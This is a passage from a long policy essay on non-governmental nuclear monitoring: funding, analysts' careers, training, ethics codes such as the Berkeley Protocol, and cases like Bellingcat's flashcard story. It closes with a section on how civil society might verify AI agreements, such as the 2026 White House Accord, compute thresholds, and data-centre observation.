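Grantees' claims of impact should also be treated with caution. Bunn, whose programme got more than half its money from MacArthur, argued that the Senate might not have approved New START in 2010 without the groups MacArthur funded. The vote was 71 to 26, so seven senators changing sides would have defeated the treaty, and a well-organised campaign could have persuaded that many. But the claim is hard to verify, because senators rarely say which report or phone call changed their minds.

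The evaluation also did not test whether outside monitoring is worth its cost. The MacArthur Foundation warned that applying the findings to the wider field would misuse them. The evaluators were looking for steps towards a global agreement, and an analyst who shows that a suspicious building is a printing works does not bring one closer. Michael Krepon, a veteran arms controller, thought that each year without a disaster takes considerable effort and should count as a success for grant-making. He has a point, but a donor who relied on that measure alone could not tell which grants were useful.

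### After 2023

Toma expected the gap to be only about $5 million a year, because a new donor, Longview Philanthropy, planned to give around $10 million, but she still predicted a large and possibly irreversible loss of experts. CNS, the Institute, FAS and 38 North all kept operating after MacArthur left. The MacArthur Foundation's evaluation of its final grants, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), found that nearly half of the ten core organisations had secured some replacement money, though most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

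Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that has made nuclear grants since 1983, is now the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security. In January 2026 it announced $8.2 million for 20 organisations, including $800,000 for Princeton (Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026)). It also runs the consortium that awarded VERTIC's grant, having founded it with Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens. The consortium's first round gave $5.44 million to 12 projects out of nearly 500 applications. Carnegie provided about $3 million of that, which is also included in its $8.2 million, so the two announcements total roughly $10.7 million.

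Donors spent most of the money on work other than monitoring. Only one of the 12 projects, VERTIC's, estimated a country's nuclear programme, and it received about 9 per cent of the money. MIT received $600,000 to study whether anyone could verify the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Most of the other projects concerned crises, escalation or the effects of nuclear war. FPRI, which Lewis and his colleagues joined that July, won $275,000 with the Monterey institute to model nuclear escalation in orbit. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation announced in *GCF Joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* that it was joining the donors, and a second call then opened in April.

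US government cuts in 2025 hit a related field harder: the documentation of human rights abuses in North Korea. The Trump administration's freeze on foreign assistance suspended money for groups that do this work, including the Database Center for North Korean Human Rights in Seoul, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *US funding freeze threatens backbone of global efforts*. Human Rights Watch warned in *North Korea's Window on the World Is at Risk of Closing* (2025) that several groups might have to close, and noted that their kind of work can reveal construction at missile sites. The groups collect eyewitness accounts of what happens inside the country, which satellite images cannot replace.

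The US government kept funding research that served its own needs. In December 2025 it renewed a $25 million, five-year grant to a group of nine universities and six national laboratories (National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA renews university consortium grant for research and development* (2025)). At $5 million a year, the grant nearly matches the donors' entire first round. It funds the training of specialists whom outside centres may later hire, but it doesn't pay anyone to check the government's claims.

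Outside centres also depend on the finances of their hosts, as CNS has found since Middlebury decided to close its degree programmes in Monterey.

### State, foundation and company money

How much a centre loses, and how quickly, probably matters more for its survival than what kind of donor leaves.

| Recipient | Donor that left | Share of budget | Time from announcement to end |
|---|---|---|---|
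| US-Korea Institute | South Korean government | About 60% | Weeks |
| Managing the Atom, Harvard | MacArthur | More than half | Nearly three years |
| Arms Control Association | MacArthur | 25% | Nearly three years |

MacArthur gave its grantees long notice, so they had time that the US-Korea Institute did not have. One grantee used a multi-year grant to win matching money from an individual donor.

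The kind of donor matters for what analysts study. A state often has a direct interest in the findings, as South Korea's government did in anything written about North Korea. Its officials can also attach conditions to the funding that sound purely administrative, such as rules about staff or accounts. A foreign state can more easily dismiss the results if the analyst's own government paid for the work, even if the analyst worked freely.

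Foundations have less at stake in a particular finding, but they choose which subjects to fund. When MacArthur revised its strategy in 2017, it stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan, although the two nuclear-armed rivals had not become less dangerous. Analysts who had hoped to study them with MacArthur's money would have had to find another donor or change subjects.

Companies that give away images usually want publicity, and a striking discovery brings more of it than a careful report that nothing has changed. They also need to keep their government customers. In 2026, though, Planet's restrictions also applied to paying customers, so a centre that had bought all its images would have had little more protection against losing access and would have needed a supplier in another country.

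A centre can reduce all these risks by taking several unrestricted multi-year grants and by disclosing who gave what, including any donated images. But very few donors offer such grants, and a small centre may not be able to turn down a large grant with conditions. Donors could help by showing what they declined to fund. The consortium has published an analysis of its nearly 500 applicants and their proposals, which gives outsiders some idea of the work they wanted to do. Only 12 of them received money.

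## Where do the analysts come from and go?

Few people study satellite images of nuclear sites for a living. Many of them learned to do it at a government agency, the IAEA or a satellite company. Others trained at a research centre and then left to work for a government.

### From research centres into government

Corey Hinderstein, who chaired NTI's working group on societal verification, has moved into government twice. Earlier, she was deputy director of the Institute and co-wrote its 2003 report on the enrichment plant at Natanz. In February 2015 she took leave from NTI to work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American warheads and works against the spread of nuclear weapons. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited enrichment at Natanz, and according to NTI's *Corey Hinderstein*, she led the Iran Task Force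 that handled the department's share of the deal.

Hinderstein returned to NTI in 2017. In November 2021 the Senate confirmed her as head of NNSA's nonproliferation office, which spends roughly $2 billion a year (ExchangeMonitor's *Hinderstein Confirmed as NNSA Nuclear Nonproliferation Head*). NNSA's new administrator, Jill Hruby, had also come from NTI, where she was a fellow after running Sandia National Laboratories.

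Hinderstein took her detailed knowledge of Iran's programme into government, along with her contacts among outside experts. NTI's recommendations on societal verification did not carry over as well, even though her office supported arms control monitoring and verification, according to the Department of Energy's *Corey Hinderstein*. The timing was poor, since Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and was not negotiating a new treaty with the United States.

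Junior staff also move into government. Sarah Lennon worked at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS) as a student and later negotiated in Moscow with deputies of the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov. She says in the center's *CNS Alumni* that her work there introduced her to the Pentagon official who hired her for her first government job. Kyle Pilutti was an intern at the Livermore weapons laboratory, then a research assistant at the Ploughshares Fund, and then a safeguards analyst at NNSA.

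### From government and industry into research centres

Frank Pabian began at the CIA's Office of Imagery Analysis and then worked at American national laboratories. From 1996 to 1998 he was a chief inspector for the IAEA in Iraq, where he looked for places that might hide weapons equipment. From 2014 to 2016 he worked at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, with the US government's authorisation (CISAC's *Frank Pabian*). After retiring from Los Alamos in 2017, he wrote for 38 North and advised Stanford's imagery team. His publications at Stanford include a 2020 report that identified a site near the Iranian town of Abadeh as Marivan, a former test site for nuclear weapons development.

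Pabian sat on Hinderstein's working group while holding posts at both Los Alamos and Ispra, according to the list of contributors in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Innovating Verification*.

Joseph Bermudez, co-author of the Lop Nur study, wrote for the defence publisher Jane's, worked at the analysis centre of the satellite company DigitalGlobe, and co-founded an imagery firm before joining 38 North and then CSIS (CSIS's *Joseph S. Bermudez Jr*). He has also written reports for US government agencies. His first book on North Korea's special forces appeared in 1988, so 38 North lost an analyst with three decades of knowledge when he left in 2018. 38 North (2018) announced several new imagery analysts as he left. Another of its analysts, Andy Dinville, had spent 17 years at DigitalGlobe and at Space Imaging, the company that launched Ikonos.

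Olli Heinonen, a Finnish scientist, spent 27 years at the IAEA and ran its safeguards department from 2005 to 2010. He then worked at Harvard, FDD and the Stimson Center. He had been inside enrichment plants and had led an IAEA team to Yongbyon, experience that hardly any other outside analyst had. But his 2020 article in 38 North argued that Kangson was not an enrichment plant, which now looks like a mistake. An inspector's experience helps with recognising equipment, but Heinonen had only the same images of Kangson's roof that other analysts had.

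Former inspectors sometimes criticize their old employer. Robert Kelley worked in the American nuclear weapons complex for more than 30 years and was a director at the IAEA, according to 38 North's *Robert Kelley*. After moving to SIPRI, he publicly questioned the IAEA's evidence that Iran had tested explosives in a chamber at Parchin. He was right to ask how good the evidence was, though the files that Israel took from Tehran later strengthened the case against Iran.

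Open Nuclear Network recruits from the IAEA, which is also based in Vienna. Marcy Fowler, who leads its analysts, spent nearly a decade as an information analyst at the agency (Open Nuclear Network's *Marcy R. Fowler*). Her colleague Sarah Laderman did similar work there and was a contractor for the US government. CSIS hired Douglas Comstock, a Navy veteran who had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, as a fellow in satellite imagery.

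### How many people move?

Nobody seems to have counted how many outside analysts used to work for governments or later went to work for them. The best place to look is Monterey, where CNS has helped train graduate students since the 1990s. The Middlebury Institute, which runs their degree, reports in *Master of Arts in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies* that 95 per cent of graduates had a job or were studying within a year, but not how many of the jobs were in government or concerned nuclear weapons.

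The Middlebury Institute's *Alumni Career Profiles* lists graduates' employers but not how many graduates went to each. The list includes the IAEA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, NNSA and three national laboratories, but also eBay, PlayStation and Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. It also includes banks, probably because the degree covers terrorism and financial crime as well. The underlying data cover the classes of 2018 to 2020 and count internships and part-time work as employment (Middlebury Institute's *Career Data Sources and Information* (2022)).

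CNS has paid for students to work at the IAEA and the UN, and some of them stayed in the field. Thomas Gray, for example, served in the US Navy for six and a half years, studied in Monterey, did a placement at the IAEA in 2015 and later got a job there. Neither CNS nor the IAEA seems to publish how many interns return as staff. But at a conference in 2015, Rose Gottemoeller and the head of the test-ban organisation both said they looked to hire people educated in Monterey, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *High Ranking Officials Praise MIIS at 2015 Carnegie Conference* (2015).

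Figures from another American school suggest that graduates have become less likely to enter government. The Bush School's *Class of 2025 Employers* (2026) covers its general degree in international affairs in Texas. The federal government employed 52 per cent of the graduates it tracked in 2023, 44 per cent in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting federal jobs. The share in non-profit organisations rose from 15 to 25 per cent in 2025. If nuclear specialists followed the same pattern, research centres may have had more applicants that year, though not necessarily the money to hire them.

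### What the moves do to the work

These career moves have fairly clear benefits. Someone who has worked on the IAEA's state evaluations knows what kind of outside finding the agency can use. An official who once worked at a research centre is more likely to know whom to call about a strange picture.

Some of these contacts cross political divides. Anderson, writing for Middlebury, describes the alumni at a 2024 meeting on the NPT in Geneva, who included a UN intern, a Kazakh diplomat and a member of a Japanese campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. In the same article, William Potter, the director of CNS, says that China's leading specialist on proliferation once took his class and that the two can still speak frankly. This is some evidence against the view that the training only serves Washington.

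It is harder to show that analysts limit what they question because they hope for a later government post. Hinderstein (2021) told senators in *Statement of Corey Hinderstein* that she had spent most of her career in civil society but had "always wanted to dedicate more of myself to public service". Many of her colleagues probably feel the same, but that doesn't show that any of them softened a finding. Public criticism of an administration does not end a career. Lewis accused the Bush White House of hiding intelligence on Syria from its own analysts, and he has since served on the board that advises the Secretary of State on arms control. American administrations change often enough that a critic of one can work for the next.

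Career hopes are more likely to discourage people from discussing secrets. In late 2010 the careers office at Columbia University's school of international affairs passed on a warning to students. It said that linking to the American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, or commenting on them online, could hurt their chances of a job at the State Department. The cables contained a good deal about Iran's nuclear programme. The dean soon told students they were free to discuss the cables, but he couldn't promise that the State Department would agree.

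Shared habits may matter more than ambition because people don't notice them. In The Middlebury Campus' *Scott Center relocates as Center for Nonproliferation Studies opens Vermont office* (2025), a student assistant at CNS said he used satellite images to study the military capabilities of "adversary countries". No one had to pressure him to use the government's category. Someone who has spent 20 years watching Russia or North Korea for an intelligence agency will probably keep watching the same country at a think tank, because that is their expertise. Such habits would produce much of the uneven coverage that Al-Sayed objects to, even if no official asked for it.

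Secrecy obligations also still bind former officials in their new jobs. Former CIA officers must, for the rest of their lives, submit what they write about intelligence for review before publication. IAEA staff have to keep safeguards information confidential after they leave. These rules can apply to opinions as well as facts. In 2013 James Doyle, a nonproliferation specialist at Los Alamos, published an article in favour of eliminating nuclear weapons. The laboratory had cleared it, but officials then decided that it contained classified information. Doyle lost his job the next year, which the laboratory attributed to a lack of funding.

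When a former intelligence analyst picks one building out of a hundred, anyone can check the picture, but readers can't tell how much the analyst's memory of secret material guided the choice. The analyst may not know either. A former inspector's silence about a suspected plant is also ambiguous, because the inspector may know nothing about it or may be unable to discuss what they know.

### Monterey changes hands

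In August 2025 Middlebury's trustees voted to end all in-person degrees in Monterey. The school there had run deficits for years, and full-time enrolment had fallen from about 750 in 2011 to under 500. About 130 full-time staff would lose their jobs, according to The Middlebury Campus' *What will it mean to close the Institute?* Middlebury admitted its last students to the nonproliferation degree in spring 2026, and they must finish by summer 2027.

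The MA in Nonproliferation and Terrorism Studies will probably survive under a new owner. Soka University of America, a private university in southern California, agreed to buy the campus, and its president announced on 19 August 2026 that it would continue selected programmes, including the MA. Soka's *Apply to the Monterey Institute* invites applications for autumn 2027 at $22,500 a semester before scholarships.

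Soka still needs its accreditor's approval for the Monterey programmes and permission to sponsor student visas. The visas are especially important because more than 40 per cent of the students come from abroad. Without visas, the degree would mostly train Americans, and critics already consider the field too American.

The staff may be harder to replace than the students. Jeff Knopf, who chaired the nonproliferation programme, expected most professors to start looking for other jobs as soon as the closure became public. By the time Soka takes over the degree, it will have admitted no new students for about a year and a half, and Soka may have to rebuild much of the teaching.

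CNS is not part of the sale. It raises its own money and remains with Middlebury, with offices in Monterey, Washington, Vienna and now Vermont, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Middlebury Concluding Programs at the Institute by Summer 2027*. The degree and the research centre will belong to different universities for the first time. Monterey students used to learn much of the practical work as paid assistants at CNS, and the value of Soka's degree will depend heavily on whether students still can. CNS staff have already spoken at Soka's summer course on nuclear politics.

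CNS's work in Vermont is small so far. *Message to the Middlebury Community from CNS Director Dr. William C. Potter* (Potter, 2026) announced undergraduate teaching there under Stephen Herzog, a political scientist who once worked at the Department of Energy. Herzog's autumn course carries half the usual credit and meets every other week. CNS had one summer intern in Vermont in 2026, and its summer programme in Monterey took eleven undergraduates in 2025. These programmes may attract people to the field, but they can't train analysts on the scale of a graduate school.

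### What a week can teach

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) started an annual training week in open-source nuclear analysis in 2025. It held the second in Montreal in 2026 with the Stanley Center, and more than two dozen people attended from countries including China, Indonesia and Kenya. According to the federation's *Reflections from the 2026 FAS Nuclear Analysis Bootcamp* (2026), participants practised working out where photographs were taken, reading satellite images and checking videos for manipulation. They also studied missiles, the production of nuclear material and the ethics of the work, and learned to file freedom-of-information requests, a way of checking one's own government.

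At the end of the week, groups worked on four problems. They assessed a North Korean missile test, evaluated the activity of China's missile force, analysed images of missile facilities and calculated how much plutonium a reactor had made. The calculation is a good example of what a beginner can learn quickly. A reactor that burns natural uranium makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day, so the total in grams is roughly

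$$M \approx 0.9\,P\,t$$

where $P$ is the heat output in megawatts and $t$ is the number of days at full power. A reactor of 20 megawatts, about the size of the older one at Yongbyon, would make 5.4 kilograms in 300 days, a little less than the Nagasaki bomb contained.

The hard part is working out how many days the reactor ran. If it ran for 150 days instead of 300, the answer is 2.7 kilograms. An analyst has to estimate the number of days from indirect signs in pictures taken days apart, and learns how much to trust these signs by watching the same reactor for years. No one can learn Korean in a week either, or gain the kind of local knowledge that led CNS to Kangson.

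Employers seem to share this view of experience. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies (2022) advertised for someone to support Bermudez, it asked for only a bachelor's degree but three to five years of directly relevant work. A newcomer can get that experience in the armed forces, an intelligence agency or a satellite company, or as an assistant at a research centre like CNS. If fewer students can work at research centres, more of the next analysts will have learned the job from governments and their suppliers.

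Short courses work best for people who already have part of the expertise. A journalist who reads Chinese or an engineer who knows reactors could learn enough in a week to start contributing. IGCC, a University of California institute, has run a summer course on nuclear policy for 22 years, and its more than 550 alumni include the current director of Livermore (IGCC 2026). That record is impressive, but the course presumably selected people already on their way to senior posts. FAS has no comparable record yet. The enthusiastic account of its 2026 course comes from a staff member who took part and includes no test of what participants could do afterwards. FAS plans a third course for summer 2027, a few months before Soka hopes to begin teaching in Monterey.

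## Can the community hold itself to common standards?

An IAEA inspector works under the agency's procedures and can lose the job for ignoring them. Outside analysts have no common procedures, because they learned the work at intelligence agencies, satellite companies, universities or week-long courses. They still use many of the same methods, some of which war crimes investigators also use. They agree much less about when to publish a finding and whether anyone should enforce rules on them.

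### Methods shared with conflict investigators

Eliot Higgins, a British blogger, set up Bellingcat in 2014 to investigate conflicts and crimes using public information. It became known for its work on the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine and on chemical weapons in Syria. According to Eurozine's *We aren’t telling you what we think*, its techniques have become a staple of journalism.

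Nuclear analysts use most of these techniques too. To find where someone took a photograph, they match its buildings, roads and ridgelines with satellite images. To date it, they can compare it with dated satellite images or use shadows. If a 10-metre pole casts a 17-metre shadow, for example, the sun was about 30 degrees above the horizon. At a known place, this angle and the shadow's direction usually fit only one time of day, in two short periods of the year. Both kinds of investigator also save web pages before anyone can delete them. They publish their reasoning as well, which let readers of Arms Control Wonk correct one another.

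War crimes investigations and nuclear monitoring differ in who uses the results. Bellingcat's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) notes that its research has served as evidence in war crimes trials. A judge can exclude such evidence, and defence lawyers can question the person who collected it. A nuclear finding usually goes to the press, where nobody has to test it and the analyst soon loses control of how it is used. An interviewee in the Stanley Center's *Feeling the Burden* (2022) described one such case, after an explosion at an Iranian nuclear facility. Analysts correctly confirmed the location. A reporter then mentioned in passing that Iran had detained an international inspector the year before over alleged traces of nitrates. The facts were right, but the article gave the false impression that the inspector had planted a bomb.

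*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* observes that open-source evidence is gaining legitimacy faster in human rights work than in nuclear monitoring, and gives shared guidelines as one reason. Another reason is that human rights investigators can supply their evidence to courts. In 2009, Mexico proposed amending the International Criminal Court's statute to make using or threatening to use nuclear weapons a war crime. States have not adopted the change, and even if they had, it would not have given nuclear monitors a court for evidence of secret enrichment.

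### What the Berkeley Protocol requires

The most developed set of guidelines is the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center. They held more than 150 consultations and launched the protocol on 1 December 2020, at an event marking 75 years since the Nuremberg trials (Nuremberg Academy). The protocol is not legally binding, and it focuses on principles because particular tools soon go out of date.

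When investigators collect something online, they should record its web address, who saved it and when, and capture the whole page along with any pictures or video. They should take only what serves a stated purpose, because collecting too much creates privacy and security risks. But if they collect too little, evidence can be lost permanently when a social media company removes a video.

To preserve the material, investigators keep one untouched copy, work on another, and log everyone who handles it. They also calculate a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since they calculated it, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. An investigator who holds the only record of the hash could replace both the file and the hash, so the hash is more convincing if someone else receives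 a copy of it on the same day.

Investigators verify material by checking its source, file and content separately. For a video, they ask who posted it first, whether the metadata fit the claimed date, and whether the scene matches the claimed place. They should test several explanations and use more than one search engine, since each ranks results differently.

### How a nuclear finding would change

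Suppose an analyst finds a new hall in a remote valley and suspects it contains centrifuges. She has three satellite images, a lorry driver's video of a delivery, and a purchasing notice from a company website. An official had suggested she look in the valley. Many analysts would publish an annotated image, a link to the video and a conclusion.

If she followed the protocol, she would first write down what else the hall might be, such as a cold store or a data centre, and what evidence would count against each possibility. She would keep each satellite image as the supplier delivered it, with its catalogue number so that others could order the same one, and draw any arrows on a copy. She would save the video and the notice straight away, because either could disappear once the story came out. Her log would also include the searches that found nothing.

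The protocol counts information as open-source only if any member of the public could observe, buy or formally request it. The official made the suggestion in a private conversation, so the recipient would have to record it as closed-source information. She should also tell readers that she had a tip. That disclosure would have helped at Natanz and Kangson.

Publishing everything could put the driver in prison. Bellingcat's *Notes from the Digital Field* (2023) describes a similar dilemma, based on several real ones, over a Ukrainian civilian's video of a Russian convoy, filmed from a flat. Showing exactly where the camera stood would have helped readers trust the video but could also have led the occupiers to the civilian. The analyst could keep a full record privately and publish one that leaves out the driver's identity and position, but readers would then have to trust her about those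 details.

These steps would make it easier for the IAEA or a rival analyst to check her work, but they wouldn't show what was inside the hall. They would also take time, and someone else might publish first.

### When should an analyst hold back?

In July 2019, the Stanley Center, an American foundation, and Open Nuclear Network held an ethics workshop in Boulder, Colorado. The participants were non-proliferation experts, open-source analysts, journalists and people from satellite companies. Hanham and Shin (2020), in *Ethics in the Age of OSINT Innocence*, acknowledge that few came from Asia, Africa or South America.

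The organisers' summary, *The Gray Spectrum* (2020), describes a dilemma from the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Two days after the tsunami, an analyst obtained a satellite image showing far worse reactor damage than the official evacuation zone implied. She thought she might be the only person outside government who had it, and she had four hours to decide what to do with it. Publishing could have helped residents protect themselves, but it could also have caused panic and hindered rescuers. She sent the image privately to contacts in several governments and non-governmental organisations.

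Her compromise gave the information to people who might act on it, but residents still had to rely on officials to tell them. It also required contacts that a newcomer would not have had. When the organisers asked participants to rate the resources available for such decisions, most said they knew of none.

*Feeling the Burden* draws on interviews with 20 analysts and eight journalists in June and July 2020. Hardly any of the analysts used an ethical framework. Analysts also reacted differently to official requests for silence. One had found what looked like an undeclared expansion of Iran's nuclear activities. Official contacts clearly wanted the analyst to wait, probably because they were negotiating access for inspectors. The analyst's team published anyway, and inspectors still got access. Another analyst, who was tracking a terrorist group in Africa, accidentally found an American and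 allied military operation and readily agreed not to publish.

Both decisions seem reasonable to me. Soldiers could have died if the second analyst had published, while the first risked upsetting a negotiation that officials had not explained. But an analyst who asks officials before publishing gives them time to prepare a response or apply pressure. Some interviewees consulted intelligence contacts about "signatures", the visible features that reveal a secret activity, because a state that reads about a signature can learn to hide it. This precaution protects intelligence work but makes the analysts somewhat less independent.

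They also disagreed about how quickly to publish. Several felt a duty to move fast in case someone less careful published first, while others deliberately avoided competing to be first.

Many interviewees answered questions about ethics by describing how they checked their facts, but an accurate finding can still do harm. In 2017 North Korea released photographs of what it said was a nuclear warhead. Melissa Hanham estimated its size and studied its wiring, then kept the measurements to herself because they might help someone design a weapon. In January 2020 an analyst saw from satellite images that Iranian missiles had hit their targets on American bases in Iraq, although the US government was playing down the attack. The analyst hesitated to post this in case it encouraged President Trump to retaliate.

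### The flashcards

In May 2021, Bellingcat's *US Soldiers Expose Nuclear Weapons Secrets Via Flashcard Apps* reported that American soldiers who guarded nuclear bombs in Europe had been memorising security procedures with free flashcard apps. Anyone could read the cards. Some had been online since 2013, and soldiers had used others as recently as April 2021.

The investigator, Foeke Postma, had searched for the names of air bases together with terms such as "WS3", the military's name for its underground weapon vaults. He found cards from all six European bases that reportedly stored American nuclear weapons. The cards identified the shelters with "hot" vaults, which probably contained bombs, and listed camera positions, patrol times and the secret words a guard should use under threat. One set of 70 cards covered Volkel in the Netherlands (SpaceWar). Postma confirmed some of the vaults by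 comparing the cards with other reports and with pictures soldiers had posted (Futurism's *Soldiers Reveal Nuclear Weapon Secrets*).

Bellingcat contacted NATO and the US military for comment before publication, and the flashcards then disappeared from the study sites. Its summary of the findings describes the guards' secret words and the security marks on badges without reproducing them. But Bellingcat also explained how to search for the cards. Vice's *U.S. Military Personnel Spilled Nuclear Secrets in Online Flashcards* found that at least two of the 50 sets were still readable in the Internet Archive after the story came out.

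The best argument for publishing is that a hostile intelligence service could have found the cards with the same simple search at any time in the previous eight years. The host governments would neither confirm nor deny that the bombs were there, which made it hard for voters to debate them. Jeffrey Lewis told Bellingcat that the secrecy existed to protect politicians and military leaders from difficult questions, not to protect the weapons from terrorists. Hans Kristensen of FAS said safety came from "effective security, not secrecy". If Bellingcat had only warned the Pentagon privately, the cards might have vanished without public explanation.

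The argument against publishing the report is that it drew attention to the cards when nobody outside the military knew whether the bases had changed their procedures. Lewis's point applies to the bombs' locations but hardly to the guards' secret words, which voters don't need to know. Security researchers who find a flaw in software often give the company about 90 days to fix it before publishing. A similar delay would have let the bases change their codes and ask the Internet Archive to remove its copies.

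Bellingcat was right to warn the military and to publish. It could have withheld the search terms until someone had checked the archives, without much harm to the public debate. Withholding them would have made the finding harder to verify for a while, so the usual rule that analysts should show their methods needs exceptions. The case is also a counterexample to the complaint that outsiders watch only America's adversaries.

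### Who would the rules keep out?

Participants at the Boulder workshop saw considerable value in a code of ethics. One analyst's mistake can damage trust in all analysts, and an analyst can cite a code when a client or employer makes an improper demand. Participants proposed a membership body that could expel people who broke its code, an ombudsman to investigate complaints, and a seal of approval for publications. Some suggested that donors should favour applicants with ethics training. The Princeton workshop's organisers add that a more formal profession might attract state funding.

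State funding could make analysts less independent, as 38 North's first host discovered. Opponents of regulation have other objections. Some at Princeton's workshop thought the current mix of people and motives produces lucky discoveries that a uniform profession would miss. Several interviewees in *Feeling the Burden* worried that formal rules would create gatekeepers. The Boulder participants themselves warned that some codes are little more than branding, and *The Gray Spectrum* found little evidence that codes improve behaviour.

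*Setting Your Moral Compass* (Hanham 2022) reports on interviews with 25 analysts in spring 2021. Nineteen had faced an ethical dilemma in their research, but only five had written guidance from their employers. The analysts most often asked for more guidance, followed by voluntary codes. Fewer than a third were interested in joining a body that would accredit them, and several freelancers feared that any regulation would hurt small operators most. The sample is small, and people who agree to an interview about ethics probably care more about it than most. Still, the interviews suggest that analysts want guidance much more than supervision.

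Standards for findings would exclude fewer people than licences for analysts. A student can save a web page, list other explanations and disclose that they received a tip without joining a professional body. Editors could require these steps before printing a story, whoever wrote the analysis. Accreditation is riskier because satellite companies, which already vet their customers, might start selling images only to accredited analysts.

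### The codes that exist

Open Nuclear Network's *Code Of Ethics* (2020) is the clearest result of the Boulder workshop. It requires staff to review each other's analysis before publication, put accuracy before speed, correct mistakes prominently, and avoid publishing information that escalates conflict. If a dilemma arises, the director decides what to publish.

The rule on escalation is the hardest to apply. Applied strictly, it could have prevented the analyst who studied the Iranian missile strikes from contradicting a misleading official account. The code also requires staff to weigh the public's need for information against possible harm, but the director must still judge which matters more in a given case.

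The network had promised to make following the code a condition of employment. The published text provides for annual training and performance evaluations but no penalties, and describes the code as a guide and "not a set of rules". In practice, an employer can discipline its own staff but has no power over anyone else.

Bellingcat has editorial standards and a staff committee that discusses dilemmas. The committee logs its decisions as precedents for later cases. These precedents are probably more useful than a list of virtues to an analyst who has four hours to decide. Publishing the decisions, with names removed, would let other groups learn from them. C4ADS, a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, has published its own statement, *Our Ethics* (2022).

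These organisations would not always reach the same decision. In 2020 Bellingcat bought leaked Russian phone and travel records to identify the agents who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. Higgins told Hanham that the scale of the case justified buying them, and that not using the data might have been unethical. Open Nuclear Network's staff may collect only open-source information and must obey local law, so the same purchase would probably have broken their code.

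*Navigating Ethical Dilemmas in Open Source Information Analysis* (Laderman, Xu and colleagues, 2022), presented at an IAEA symposium, proposed a code that both non-governmental groups and verification organisations could use. As of late 2026, no code seems to bind nuclear analysts at different employers, and no outside body can punish a breach. The Stanley Center has suggested that donors ask applicants how they will handle ethical problems, which would tie some ethical commitments to funding but would not affect freelancers who pay for their own images.

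## Would civil-society verification work for AI agreements?

Nuclear analysts can compare their findings with treaties that have been in force for decades. No treaty limits how powerful states or companies may make their AI systems, so anyone monitoring AI developers has to start with what the developers have promised.

### What there is to verify in December 2026

The main American promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary and lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI.

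The Accord set no dates at first. On 3 December the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls that keep models out of computer systems they should not enter. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

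Outsiders can check very little of what the Accord's signatories have committed to. A press release would show that a company has hired an auditor but not what the auditor may look at, and the companies have made no dated commitment to publish the findings. A company that commits only to aim to hold a board meeting has arguably kept its word if it tries and fails. The signatories are all American, so other governments learn nothing from the Accord about China's developers, and China gains no right to check American ones.

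Binding limits would give outsiders more to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include a speed limit on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build their successors. The company's letter to a British parliamentary committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), lists this among five principles Amodei has proposed.

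Other proposals limit the computing power used to train a model. The total number of arithmetic operations in training is a rough measure of the model's scale. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup>. Developers may exceed these thresholds but take on extra duties if they do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

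Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looked at how states had checked compliance with three kinds of nuclear agreement. Baker concluded that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need ways to check chips without exposing a company's secrets, and states would need to build an incomplete system early so that they could close its gaps quickly once they had the political will.

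That study is now mainly useful as history. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues went on to describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to them. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Half of the layers in a scheme designed for states therefore depend on something close to Rotblat's idea, although most technical research concerns the hardware.

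### What a data centre looks like from outside

Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, monitors data centres much as nuclear analysts monitor reactors. It uses satellite images, building and air-quality permits, and companies' public statements. AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large site needs rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building. An analyst can count the fans, estimate how much heat they remove, and work out roughly how much power the chips can draw. Permits for backup generators provide a second estimate. Epoch estimates that the large sites in the database it launched in November 2025 held about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

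The power of a site sets a limit on how much training it can do. If the site draws power $P$ and each chip needs $p$, including its share of the cooling, the number of operations in a time $t$ is at most about

$$C = \frac{P}{p}\,f\,u\,t$$

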